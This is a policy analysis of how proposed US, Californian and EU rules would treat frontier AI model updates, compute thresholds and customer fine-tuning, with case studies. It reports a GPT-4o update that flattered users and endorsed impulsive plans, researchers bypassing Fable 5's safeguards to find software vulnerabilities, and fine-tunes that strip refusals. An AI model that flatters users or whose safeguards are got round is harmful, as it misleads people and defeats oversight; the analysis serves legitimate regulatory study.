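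Case C becomes harder if the developer trained the successor partly on the older model's answers. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, officials could argue that the computing used to produce those answers should count, since computing power includes resources used to "run" models. Counting the older model's own training would be a much bigger step.

If compute is added up across updates, a small update can also push a model just below the threshold over it. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and its developer adds 2 × 10^24 each month. The fifth update brings the total to exactly 10^26, which does not exceed the threshold, and the sixth takes it over. The sixth update may be no more important than the fifth, but it is the first the government would hear about. A developer near the threshold would also have a reason to call each version a new model, while one already over it would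 prefer to call each version the same model.

### California's counting rule

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) settles Case B. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and requires developers to count compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that they apply to an earlier model. The model in Case B would therefore become a frontier model when its total training compute passed the threshold.

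This rule also prevents a developer from staying below the threshold by stopping the original run early and doing the rest of the training later. Preventing this matters more as companies put more computing into reinforcement learning. Copying the rule into either Senate bill would take one sentence, but it would decide only which models are covered. The bill would still need to specify what a developer must do about an update. SB 53 separately requires developers to report on substantially modified models.

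The Romney bill would count a software firm as a developer if it uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune another company's model that was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 apparently would not, because it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, and the firm did not do the original training.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have had a state agency set separate computing thresholds from 2027 for original models and for models made by fine-tuning a covered model. Officials could then have exempted the small update in Case A without exempting a much larger update to the same model. However, the exemption would also have covered a small fine-tune that removed the model's refusals.

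Case C also falls outside the definition in California's SB 53, because a new model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has no earlier version whose training could count toward the threshold.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Case C has turned out to cover a large share of frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the company's count includes reinforcement learning, so the omission of later training does not explain the low figures.

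Most of the year's Claude models would therefore have fallen outside the Romney framework and both bills. Anthropic could have released them without a licence, an evaluation or a notice, and then updated them freely until their total training compute reached the threshold.

The company did not say which models were above or below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov pointed out on LessWrong that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations, and he guessed that several versions of the cheaper Opus had used less. If so, the three texts would still cover the models that worry officials most, at least for now. Nesov also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were probably continuing to train existing models and releasing the results as new versions. In that case, whether some of those versions are covered would depend on the rule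 for adding up training runs.

Kaplan's data also show why the amount of original training is a poor guide to an update's effect. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic used different test settings for some scores, so the exact gaps may be unreliable, but reinforcement learning seems to have made the later models considerably more capable.

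Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

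A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the models in all three cases. In Case B, the model would already have been covered at its first release, so nobody would need to decide whether to add the later training to the total. That question would instead arise for smaller models, such as one trained with 7 × 10^24 operations and then with 4 × 10^24 more.

### How quickly the line becomes outdated

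A fixed threshold covers less over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. In its comments on the Romney framework, MIRI put the halving time for the compute needed at about eight months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated a gain of about six times a year.

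For each document, the table starts with a model that needed exactly 10^26 training operations when the document appeared. It shows how many operations an equally capable model would need in December 2026 at each of the two rates.

| Starting point | Months elapsed | Halving every 8 months | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | 37 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Romney framework, April 2024 | 32 | 6 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 |
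| Romney bill, December 2024 | 24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | 14 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

For example, at MIRI's rate, the computing requirement halves every eight months, so after 32 months it is a sixteenth of the original. At the faster rate, it falls by a factor of about 120 over the same period, so a developer could match a model just below the Romney framework's threshold with less than a hundredth of the computing.

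These figures are rough, and the smallest are probably too low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in training methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. Efficiency gains measured on the largest models may therefore shrink in a run a hundred times smaller. Even so, at MIRI's slower rate, the compute needed to match a model trained at the Risk Evaluation Act's threshold had fallen by more than two-thirds in 14 months.

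Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help only temporarily, because a tenfold cut offsets about 27 months of progress at MIRI's rate, or about 15 months at the faster rate.

### Who could move the line

The Romney framework calls for reassessing the threshold "on a regular basis", but does not specify who would do this or whether they could change the threshold without Congress. MIRI wanted the regulator to have that power so that it could "nimbly update" the threshold.

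The Romney bill did not go that far. The Secretary of Commerce would send Congress recommended changes, "if any", to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, based on what models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The existing definition would stay in force until Congress passed a new law. If the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, the first recommendations would have been due in December 2026, the month of Kaplan's disclosure.

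Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule at any time, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and normally needs the President's signature, and the Act provides no faster procedure. The Act improves on the Romney bill by giving Congress a finished definition to vote on. The Secretary could propose changes beyond a new compute threshold, such as a rule for adding up training runs or a test of what a model can do.

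California also leaves the decision to legislators, but on a tighter schedule. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to a California Legislature analysis. State officials have also proposed standards for every AI company, with independent testing at all stages of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

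A lower threshold could also cover models already in use. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a developer whose existing model became an advanced system would have to join the testing programme even if it never changed the model. Under the Romney bill, the evaluation and notice requirements apply only to a person "seeking to deploy" a covered model, so a newly covered model could stay on the market without meeting either, at least until its next update.

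### The case for counting operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, which is a great advantage for a threshold. MIRI hoped that capability tests would eventually replace compute thresholds, but noted that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after it is trained. A rule that requires notice before training, like the Romney framework's, therefore needs a trigger other than capability. A high threshold also spares small companies, which mattered to the framework's sponsors because they did not want to keep new firms out of the market.

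California's legislators seem to have wanted similar advantages. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), when the state's technology department recommends new definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell that the law covers them, how complex the decision is and whether outsiders can check it. A count of operations does well on the first two tests but worse on the third, because the leading companies usually keep their figures secret. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude, so an official relying on public estimates might have assumed that the law covered models that were below the threshold.

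The more serious objection is that the compute count no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence of this because it comes from its own records and the company is asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models. Kaplan also warned that a limit on only the first stage of training could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. California's counting rule removes that incentive, but a developer can still stay below the threshold by training more efficiently.

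A test of a model's abilities would deal with Case C, and it would also cover updates that take almost no training, such as adding a new tool. But, as with the phrase "substantially modifies", developers would often have to test a version to find out whether the law covered it. A workable compromise would be to use a low training-compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which of those models are subject to further duties. The low threshold would exempt most small developers, and a large developer could not avoid the tests simply by training its next model more efficiently.

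## Typical and real updates tested against the four texts

The table below shows what each text would require for six updates to a model that is above the training-compute threshold, or that does not need to be under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. It assumes that the developer met every requirement when it first released the model. OpenAI or Anthropic has made the first four kinds of update since April 2025. The last two are hypothetical.

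"Stated" means the text's own words give the answer, and "inferred" means a reader has to fill a gap. "Undefined" means the wording supports two answers about equally well. Deciding that also takes a reader's judgment, so "undefined" cells count as inferred.

| Update | Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Romney framework | Romney bill | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same name | Re-evaluation by the company (inferred) | Relicensing (inferred) | Undefined (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) |
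| Changed system prompt | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) |
| Urgent safeguard fix | Nothing (inferred) | Undefined (inferred) | Nothing if the model stayed available, undefined if the developer had withdrawn it (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) |
| Same model, different safeguards for different users | Notification (inferred) | Relicensing (inferred) | Undefined (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) |
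| Fine-tuning by a customer that sells the result | Undefined (inferred) | Undefined (inferred) | Notification and re-evaluation (stated) | Undefined (inferred) |
| New tools or autonomy | Undefined (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) | Undefined (inferred) |

Only one of the 24 answers is stated in the four texts, and it concerns a customer, not the company that built the model. In the last column, the answer "nothing" assumes that the Secretary of Energy has not asked for materials and that participating in the testing programme does not require submitting every version.

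### New weights under an old name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI called the product GPT-4o throughout. It had made five major updates to the model since May 2024, each with new post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's first stage of training).

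Under the Romney framework, the April version would probably have needed its own licence, because evaluators had never seen those weights. But the evaluators would have checked only its safeguards against the framework's four risks, which do not include flattery. The model would probably have received its licence and reached the public later, still with the flattery. An evaluation under the Romney bill would have missed the flattery for the same reason.

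The Risk Evaluation Act covers more, because its definition of losing control of a system includes cases where the system departs from its designers' rules. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so Department of Energy testers could have looked for it. But OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly that the testers would have needed access before its release.

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would rely on the company's own testing programme, but a company can test an update and still release a bad one, as OpenAI did. OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model, checked it for safety and then gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests and the user trial looked good. Some of the experts thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

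The user trial is a problem for both bills because giving a candidate version to a few customers is already a way to "provide access" outside the developer's custody. If each new set of weights counts as a new model, the developer would have to notify the Commerce Department before the trial, even for candidates it later abandoned.

Requiring notice only of changes the developer thought important would not have been enough either. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and its release notes contained little about what had changed. OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

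Restoring the old version should be the easiest update to permit. Even if every version counts as a separate model, officials have already dealt with the earlier one. A licensing law would still need to say that a licence for the new version does not cancel the old licence. Otherwise, a developer might not be allowed to undo a mistake.

### Edits to the system prompt

OpenAI's Sunday-night edit changed how the model behaved without changing its weights. Other edits only supply facts. For example, a Claude system prompt that the software developer Willison (2026) posted in August included a note that Anthropic had suspended two of its products in June, after the model's training data ended.

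None of the four texts seems to require anything for either edit. Customers had the same model before and after, so it is hard to call either edit a release. This conclusion is least certain under the Romney framework, because a system prompt can be a safeguard. If evaluators had licensed a model whose system prompt included an instruction to refuse questions about growing pathogens, deleting that instruction would change what they had approved.

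A rule could try to separate the two kinds of edit by their effect on the model's behaviour, but OpenAI would then have needed to give notice or run a test before making the quickest repair it had. Requiring the company to notify officials within a day or two after the edit would have avoided that delay.

### A repair to a withdrawn model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government put export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

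The company then trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The new classifier blocked the researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Officials from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day.

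Anthropic restored access to the model on 1 July, after customers had been without it for nearly three weeks. Restoring access fits the Romney bill's definition of "deploy" fairly well. If Anthropic had changed the classifier while customers were still using the model, the bill would probably have required nothing, because they already had access. A developer that withdrew a faulty model might therefore have to evaluate it again and give notice when bringing it back, while one that left the model running during the repair would not. This discourages developers from withdrawing faulty models. Regulations could remove that incentive by exempting a returning model if the only change is a stronger safeguard.

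The case also gives some idea of how long a review of a single safeguard needs to take. The government lifted its order after 18 days. If Anthropic had sent a notice on 1 July and waited for a full 90-day review, Fable 5 would have returned on 29 September. This is only one case, though, and both sides had strong reasons to hurry. Anthropic's own tests also found that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which suggested that the fault was minor.

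On 7 August Anthropic changed the safeguards again, this time to block less. Fable 5 had been passing many biology questions, including everyday ones about lab results and symptoms, to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change cut these handovers by about 85 per cent in the company's tests.

The Romney framework's evaluators would judge whether safeguards are sufficient, so the case for relicensing is stronger for the August change than for the June one. A rule with a fast route for urgent fixes would need a way to distinguish the two. The developer's description would not help much, since a company can fairly call either one an improvement. A more useful test is whether the model will now answer anything it used to refuse. That test would have sent the June classifier through the fast route and the August change to an evaluator, even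 though most of the questions that change unblocked were harmless.

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, it promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards, and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised to start deploying a fix for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed the danger. None of the four texts clearly requires this arrangement, in which the developer notifies the government but does not have to wait before deploying a change.

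### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls them "the same underlying model". Its September *System Card* (2026) described the previous pair as two configurations of a single model.

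The arrangement resembles the Romney framework's licence tiers, under which Fable could be licensed for public use and Mythos for vetted customers. However, in the text from Senator Reed's office, the tier depends on the risk of "the frontier model", and both products use the same model. To license them separately, evaluators would have to assign the tier to the model together with its safeguards. A developer licensed to sell only Fable would then need another licence before offering Mythos to anyone. Officials did something similar in June, when they allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations four days before lifting the controls entirely.

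The Romney bill has no tiers, so the outcome depends on whether Fable and Mythos are one model or two. If they are one model and the Under Secretary prohibits Mythos as too dangerous, the prohibition also covers Fable. An executive who knowingly kept selling Fable could then go to prison, even if Fable's safeguards were excellent. That would be a strange result, because the Under Secretary is supposed to judge whether the developer has "sufficiently mitigated" the risks.

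Treating the products as two models would save Fable, but they differ mainly in their safeguards, so each change to Fable's filters would then arguably create another model that needs its own evaluation and notice. On that reading, the June repair would have needed both even if Fable had stayed online. A developer would struggle to argue that safeguards define a model when it wants to protect Fable from a prohibition but are irrelevant when it wants to edit a filter. Officials would have the opposite problem if they wanted to prohibit Fable along with the other product and also review each filter change.

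Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a developer in good standing could release both Mythos and Fable. The department would learn most by testing Mythos, because someone who defeated all of Fable's extra safeguards would have roughly what a Mythos customer has. If Mythos did badly, Fable's safety would depend on its filters, so later changes to them would matter much more than if Mythos had done well.

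The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would probably just require the company to add an entry to its registered information. None of the texts deals with a customer who moves from Fable to Mythos, which gives the customer a much less restricted model without changing either product. The Romney framework would limit such moves only if the licence specified who counts as a vetted customer.

### Who is the developer when a customer fine-tunes

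Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers patients' questions in the style of its doctors. It uploads 10,000 letters to an AI company's fine-tuning service and starts the training. The training runs on the company's servers, and the new weights never leave them. The hospital then puts the assistant on its website as part of a paid service.

In the Senate text of the Romney bill, a developer is anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, including by "taking steps to initiate a training run". The hospital qualifies because it chose the data and started the run. The AI company also qualifies because it carried out the run, and the bill doesn't limit a model to one developer. When the hospital sells patients access to the assistant, it deploys a covered model and must complete an evaluation and give notice, which is the stated answer in the table.

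The AI company's position is less clear. Deploying a model means providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". The company has custody of the new weights and lets the hospital use them, so it may have deployed the fine-tuned model before any patient saw it. On that reading, it would owe a notice for every customer's version, which could mean thousands of notices. The company would argue that it had only continued to provide the model it had already evaluated, but the customer's training might have weakened that model's refusals.

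If only the hospital's own doctors use the assistant, the hospital has probably not deployed it, because it has not given access to anyone outside the hospital. Any duty would then fall on the AI company, which may know very little about what the hospital is doing.

The hospital would also have trouble running the evaluation. It would have to test whether an assistant trained on letters to patients gives more help with nerve agents than a person could get without a covered model, and it is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge the answers. The AI company could run the evaluation as part of the service, but the bill has no rule on whether one developer's evaluation can count for another, though regulations could allow it.

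Under the Senate text of the Risk Evaluation Act, the AI company is plainly a developer, since it produced the original model. The hospital is a developer only if its 10,000 letters substantially modified that model. If they did, and the hospital has not joined the testing programme, it may not offer the assistant to patients, and doing so would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The AI company could still lawfully supply the assistant, and the hospital could lawfully buy it, because the ban applies to each person separately.

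Neither framework defines "developer". The one-page plan from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop models "used in high-risk situations", and answering patients' questions may well be such a situation. If so, the hospital could need a licence because of how it uses the model, whether or not fine-tuning counts as development.

The most workable rule would probably make whoever controls the weights responsible for testing. When the training happens on the AI company's servers, the company can screen the customer's data and check afterwards that the model still refuses harmful requests, so it should be responsible for the test. A customer that downloads the weights and trains them on its own machines would have to run the test itself, because nobody else can. This rule would spare the hospital an evaluation it cannot run, but it might also lead AI companies to stop offering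 fine-tuning on sensitive subjects.

### New tools for an unchanged model

Suppose a developer lets an existing model operate a customer's computer and work overnight without supervision. The weights, filters and customers stay the same, so the two Romney texts would probably require nothing. The Risk Evaluation Act might treat the new product as a "program, or tool" that needs its own tests. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would leave the matter to the company's risk management and testing programmes, and the senators did not specify whether those programmes cover products or only models.

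OpenAI already treats such a change as a reason to test. It has described bringing in internal and external red-teamers for frontier models and for models "introducing risky new product surfaces". A law could use a similar trigger, but it would have to define "risky", which OpenAI can leave to its own judgment.

The Romney bill offers an indirect solution, because the Under Secretary designs the evaluation and could require developers to test a model with powerful tools attached, including ones they do not yet plan to sell. A model that can search scientific papers and run laboratory software may complete tasks that it could not if it only answered questions. If the evaluation had covered those tools, adding them later would matter less. Nobody can test a model with tools that do not exist yet, so the result would become less reliable as products improved.

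### Four Gemini models in seven weeks

Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth model in the family, 49 days later, on 18 November (*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The other two models are Hydrogen, which is faster than Neon, and Carbon, which is more powerful, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026).

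Suppose the Romney bill were law, each model received a full 90-day review, and Google kept launching models at this rate of four every 49 days. The number of reviews open at any time would settle at 90 × 4/49, or about seven.

The four models alone could not have produced seven open reviews. If Argon's review had begun on 30 September, it could have run until 29 December, so all four reviews would have been open together from 18 November. There would have been seven only if Google had kept launching models at the same pace until late December. The rate is also uncertain. The four launches spanned 49 days with only three gaps between them, and a rate based on those gaps implies about 5.5 open reviews. Counting from 13 October, when Google opened Argon to everyone, could raise the figure to as many as ten.

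Other assumptions would lower the figure. The Under Secretary "may" review a model but does not have to, and could finish in less than 90 days. Some of Google's models might not exceed the computing threshold, and outsiders may have no way to find out. Hydrogen in particular could be a smaller model that took less training. Because the bill does not clearly bar companies from releasing a model during its review, seven open reviews would not necessarily delay any launches. If Congress added such a bar, each launch would come up to 90 days later, but Google could still release as many models a year if officials reviewed them in parallel.

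A slow review could also end after a newer model had superseded the one under review. On 19 November, about five weeks after Argon had opened to everyone, Constantin (2026) reported in *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'* that Neon had replaced it in the Gemini app. Argon's review could have had another 40 days to run. Anthropic's releases are nearly as close together. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, the system card for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, leaving gaps of 84 and 69 days. If reviews of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had started on those dates and used their full time, each would still have been open when the next version appeared.

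These are all new models with new names, which the bill covers fairly clearly. Updates would add more reviews. With 90 days for each review, GPT-4o's five major updates in about a year would have added an average of 1.2 open reviews at any time. An office could handle that for a handful of companies, but not a review of every edited prompt and filter, so officials would have to use their discretion to ignore most of those edits.

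The bill would let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, in addition to its other staff, and at least eight agencies would each have to lend it one or more employees. But the office would have to prioritize rereviews of prohibited models, so several repaired models arriving together would further delay first reviews, including any for updates.

### Who would settle the undefined cells

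For the two frameworks, only Congress could settle them, by writing a bill.

The Romney bill gives the Under Secretary a general power to issue regulations and requires developers to follow them when they run the evaluation. Before 2024, that power would probably have been enough to settle what counts as deploying an updated model, because under *Chevron* (1984) judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading of a law themselves, though they can give weight to an agency's view if its reasoning is persuasive.

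The Court still lets Congress expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. A judge then asks whether the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons. This makes some possible rules on updates under the Romney bill much safer in court than others. The bill expressly lets the Secretary of Commerce set timelines, so a rule requiring notice a week before a deployment would be fairly secure. Most choices about how to design the evaluation, including which tools to attach to the model, would also be fairly secure.

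A rule that replacing a model's weights counts as deploying it again would be more open to legal challenge. Congress would have defined "deploy" itself and given no one the power to refine the definition, and a developer would argue that the power to implement a section does not include the power to widen it. Officials could answer that the evaluation must be able to assess a model's weights, so an evaluation of the old weights cannot cover new ones. That argument might well succeed, but it would not help with system prompts, for which officials would have little support in the bill.

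The Department of Energy would have less scope under the Risk Evaluation Act, because its only rulemaking power there is to propose a new definition of an advanced AI system for Congress to approve. The department could publish its view of what "participate" or "substantially modifies" means, but courts would ultimately decide. A ruling might take years, because a case would probably arise only after the department had tried to fine someone. Most companies would rather follow the department's view than risk a fine of $1 million a day by challenging it.

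Penalties also affect how courts read unclear words. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids before the government can punish them, and courts apply this requirement most strictly to crimes. Under the rule of lenity, they also resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The Romney bill reserves prison for people who knowingly deploy a prohibited model. An executive who released a retrained version, believing it was a new model, would have a strong defence, because the bill doesn't define when a changed model becomes a new one.

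The Under Secretary could weaken that defence by stating in each prohibition exactly what it covers, such as any model trained further from the same weights. The executive could then hardly claim to have had no warning, but could still argue that the order went beyond the bill.

The prison sentence might also lead courts to read the duty to send notices more narrowly, even though violating that duty carries only fines. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Supreme Court said that a law with both criminal and civil uses must have the same meaning in each, so the rule of lenity can affect both. If a judge read "deploy" narrowly to keep an executive out of prison, developers could rely on that reading to release updates without a notice. Defining "deploy" separately for each provision would avoid this.

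Fair notice matters for large fines too. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against two television networks because the regulator had not warned broadcasters that brief nudity or swearing could break its rules. The ruling also threw out more than $1.2 million in fines on stations owned by or affiliated with one of the networks. The Risk Evaluation Act would fine developers nearly that much each day, even if they did not know they were breaking the law. The hospital in the earlier example could fairly object that it had no way to tell whether 10,000 letters were a substantial modification. That objection would be much weaker if the department had published a clear test beforehand, though a court could still decide that the test was wrong.

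## How other laws and bills define an update, and the case for and against re-approval

California's SB 53, two European Union documents on general-purpose AI models, and US medical device law each include a rule for changed versions of a model or device. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would add another.

| Rule | Trigger | What the company must do | Must it wait for approval? |
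|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Release of a "substantially modified" frontier model | Publish a report by the time of release | No |
| EU guidelines | Another company modifies a model, using more than a third of its original training compute | Take on a provider's duties for the modification | No |
| EU code of practice | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks | Reassess the risks and update its report before the change goes live | No |
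| US device law | A significant change to an approved device that no agreed plan covers | Apply to the regulator again | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | A significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a risk assessment | Publish a report by the time of release | No |

### California and the European Union

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore fix a faulty filter and release the fix the same night, as long as it published any required report.

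The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer doesn't follow its own test. But a developer could choose a test that very few updates would meet. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so a test based on the developer's expectations would probably have missed it.

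The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat changes to a model differently depending on who makes them. If the original developer trains the model further, it remains the same model, even after customers have begun using it. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is 10^26 operations.

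The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach this level. The rule would exempt the hospital that fine-tunes a model on 10,000 letters, but it would also exempt the cheap fine-tuning that MIRI warned can remove a model's refusals.

Treating every later version as the same model would badly weaken the Romney bill, because a developer could argue that one notice covered them all. It does less harm in the EU, where the duty to assess and reduce the most serious risks lasts as long as the model is on the market. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, describes how to meet that duty. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update it if the signatory has reason to believe the explanation no longer holds.

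The code's examples of what might undermine the explanation include further training, new tools, a serious incident and the discovery that earlier tests were unreliable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment and report before customers get the change, but does not have to wait for a reply. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

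This is close to what Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, since it covers new information about an unchanged model as well as updates. It also avoids the question of when an updated model becomes a new one, which is a major difficulty in the Romney bill. Its main weakness is that the developer decides whether its own explanation still holds.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

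The maker of an approved medical device in the United States must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that affects the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for software that improves with new data. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a maker submit a plan for future changes. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

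In guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA asks makers of AI devices to describe their planned changes, set out a method for developing and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits. For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours on scans could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and promise to release the new version only if it missed no more tumours than the old one. The agency can also require the maker to report if the device does not work as predicted in the plan.

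A similar provision would have suited the Romney framework. A developer could have got permission in advance for any change that only made a filter stricter, such as Anthropic's June 2026 repair to Fable 5. Anthropic might also have got advance permission for the August change to the model's biology safeguards, provided testers got no more help with growing pathogens than before.

Further training is harder to plan for. A device has a stated purpose, and the FDA expects planned changes to stay within it. A frontier model has no comparable limit, and its developer often cannot predict which new abilities a month of training will produce. Approving changes in advance also requires an initial approval that can include the plan. The Romney framework's licence would serve as one, but neither Senate bill has an equivalent.

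### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill's provisions come from the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that the Future of Privacy Forum compared with state laws in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act would replace much of SB 53. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Trahan's office lists that law and similar laws in New York and Illinois among those the bill is meant to displace.

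Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would require a public report before or when a developer releases a substantially modified model. But it defines the term, as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its three examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. The Romney bill deals poorly with new tools, but this definition would cover the important ones even if the weights stayed the same.

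New weights fit the definition less well. A developer that retrains a model and offers it to the same customers under the same name could argue that it has not changed how it deploys the model. Officials could answer that the retrained model is a new one, which also needs a report. They could also cite the bill's definition of a frontier model, which counts compute from "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" and so seems to treat training as a modification.

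A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. Because Congress would have expressly delegated this authority, the criteria would be much easier to defend in court than a rule based on the word "deploy" in the Romney bill. They would still have to fit the statutory definition, so a rule that covered all retraining might be open to challenge.

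The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company could probably test a candidate version on a few users without publishing a report.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. The verifier would report at least every six months. If a material change to a model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to send a new report to the company and the Under Secretary within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an assessment at any time, including after a substantial modification.

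None of this would delay an update, but section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold is high, because a catastrophic risk means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A preliminary order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding.

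These orders would solve two problems that the Romney bill leaves open. Under that bill, a developer might escape a prohibition by retraining the model and calling the result new. A FRONTIER Act order would cover any version made by changing the weights, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A developer that had fixed the fault could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

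The second problem concerned products such as Fable and Mythos, which share a model but have different safeguards. The Secretary could limit an order to cases where certain safeguards were missing, or to certain customers, so that officials could suspend Mythos without taking Fable away from the public.

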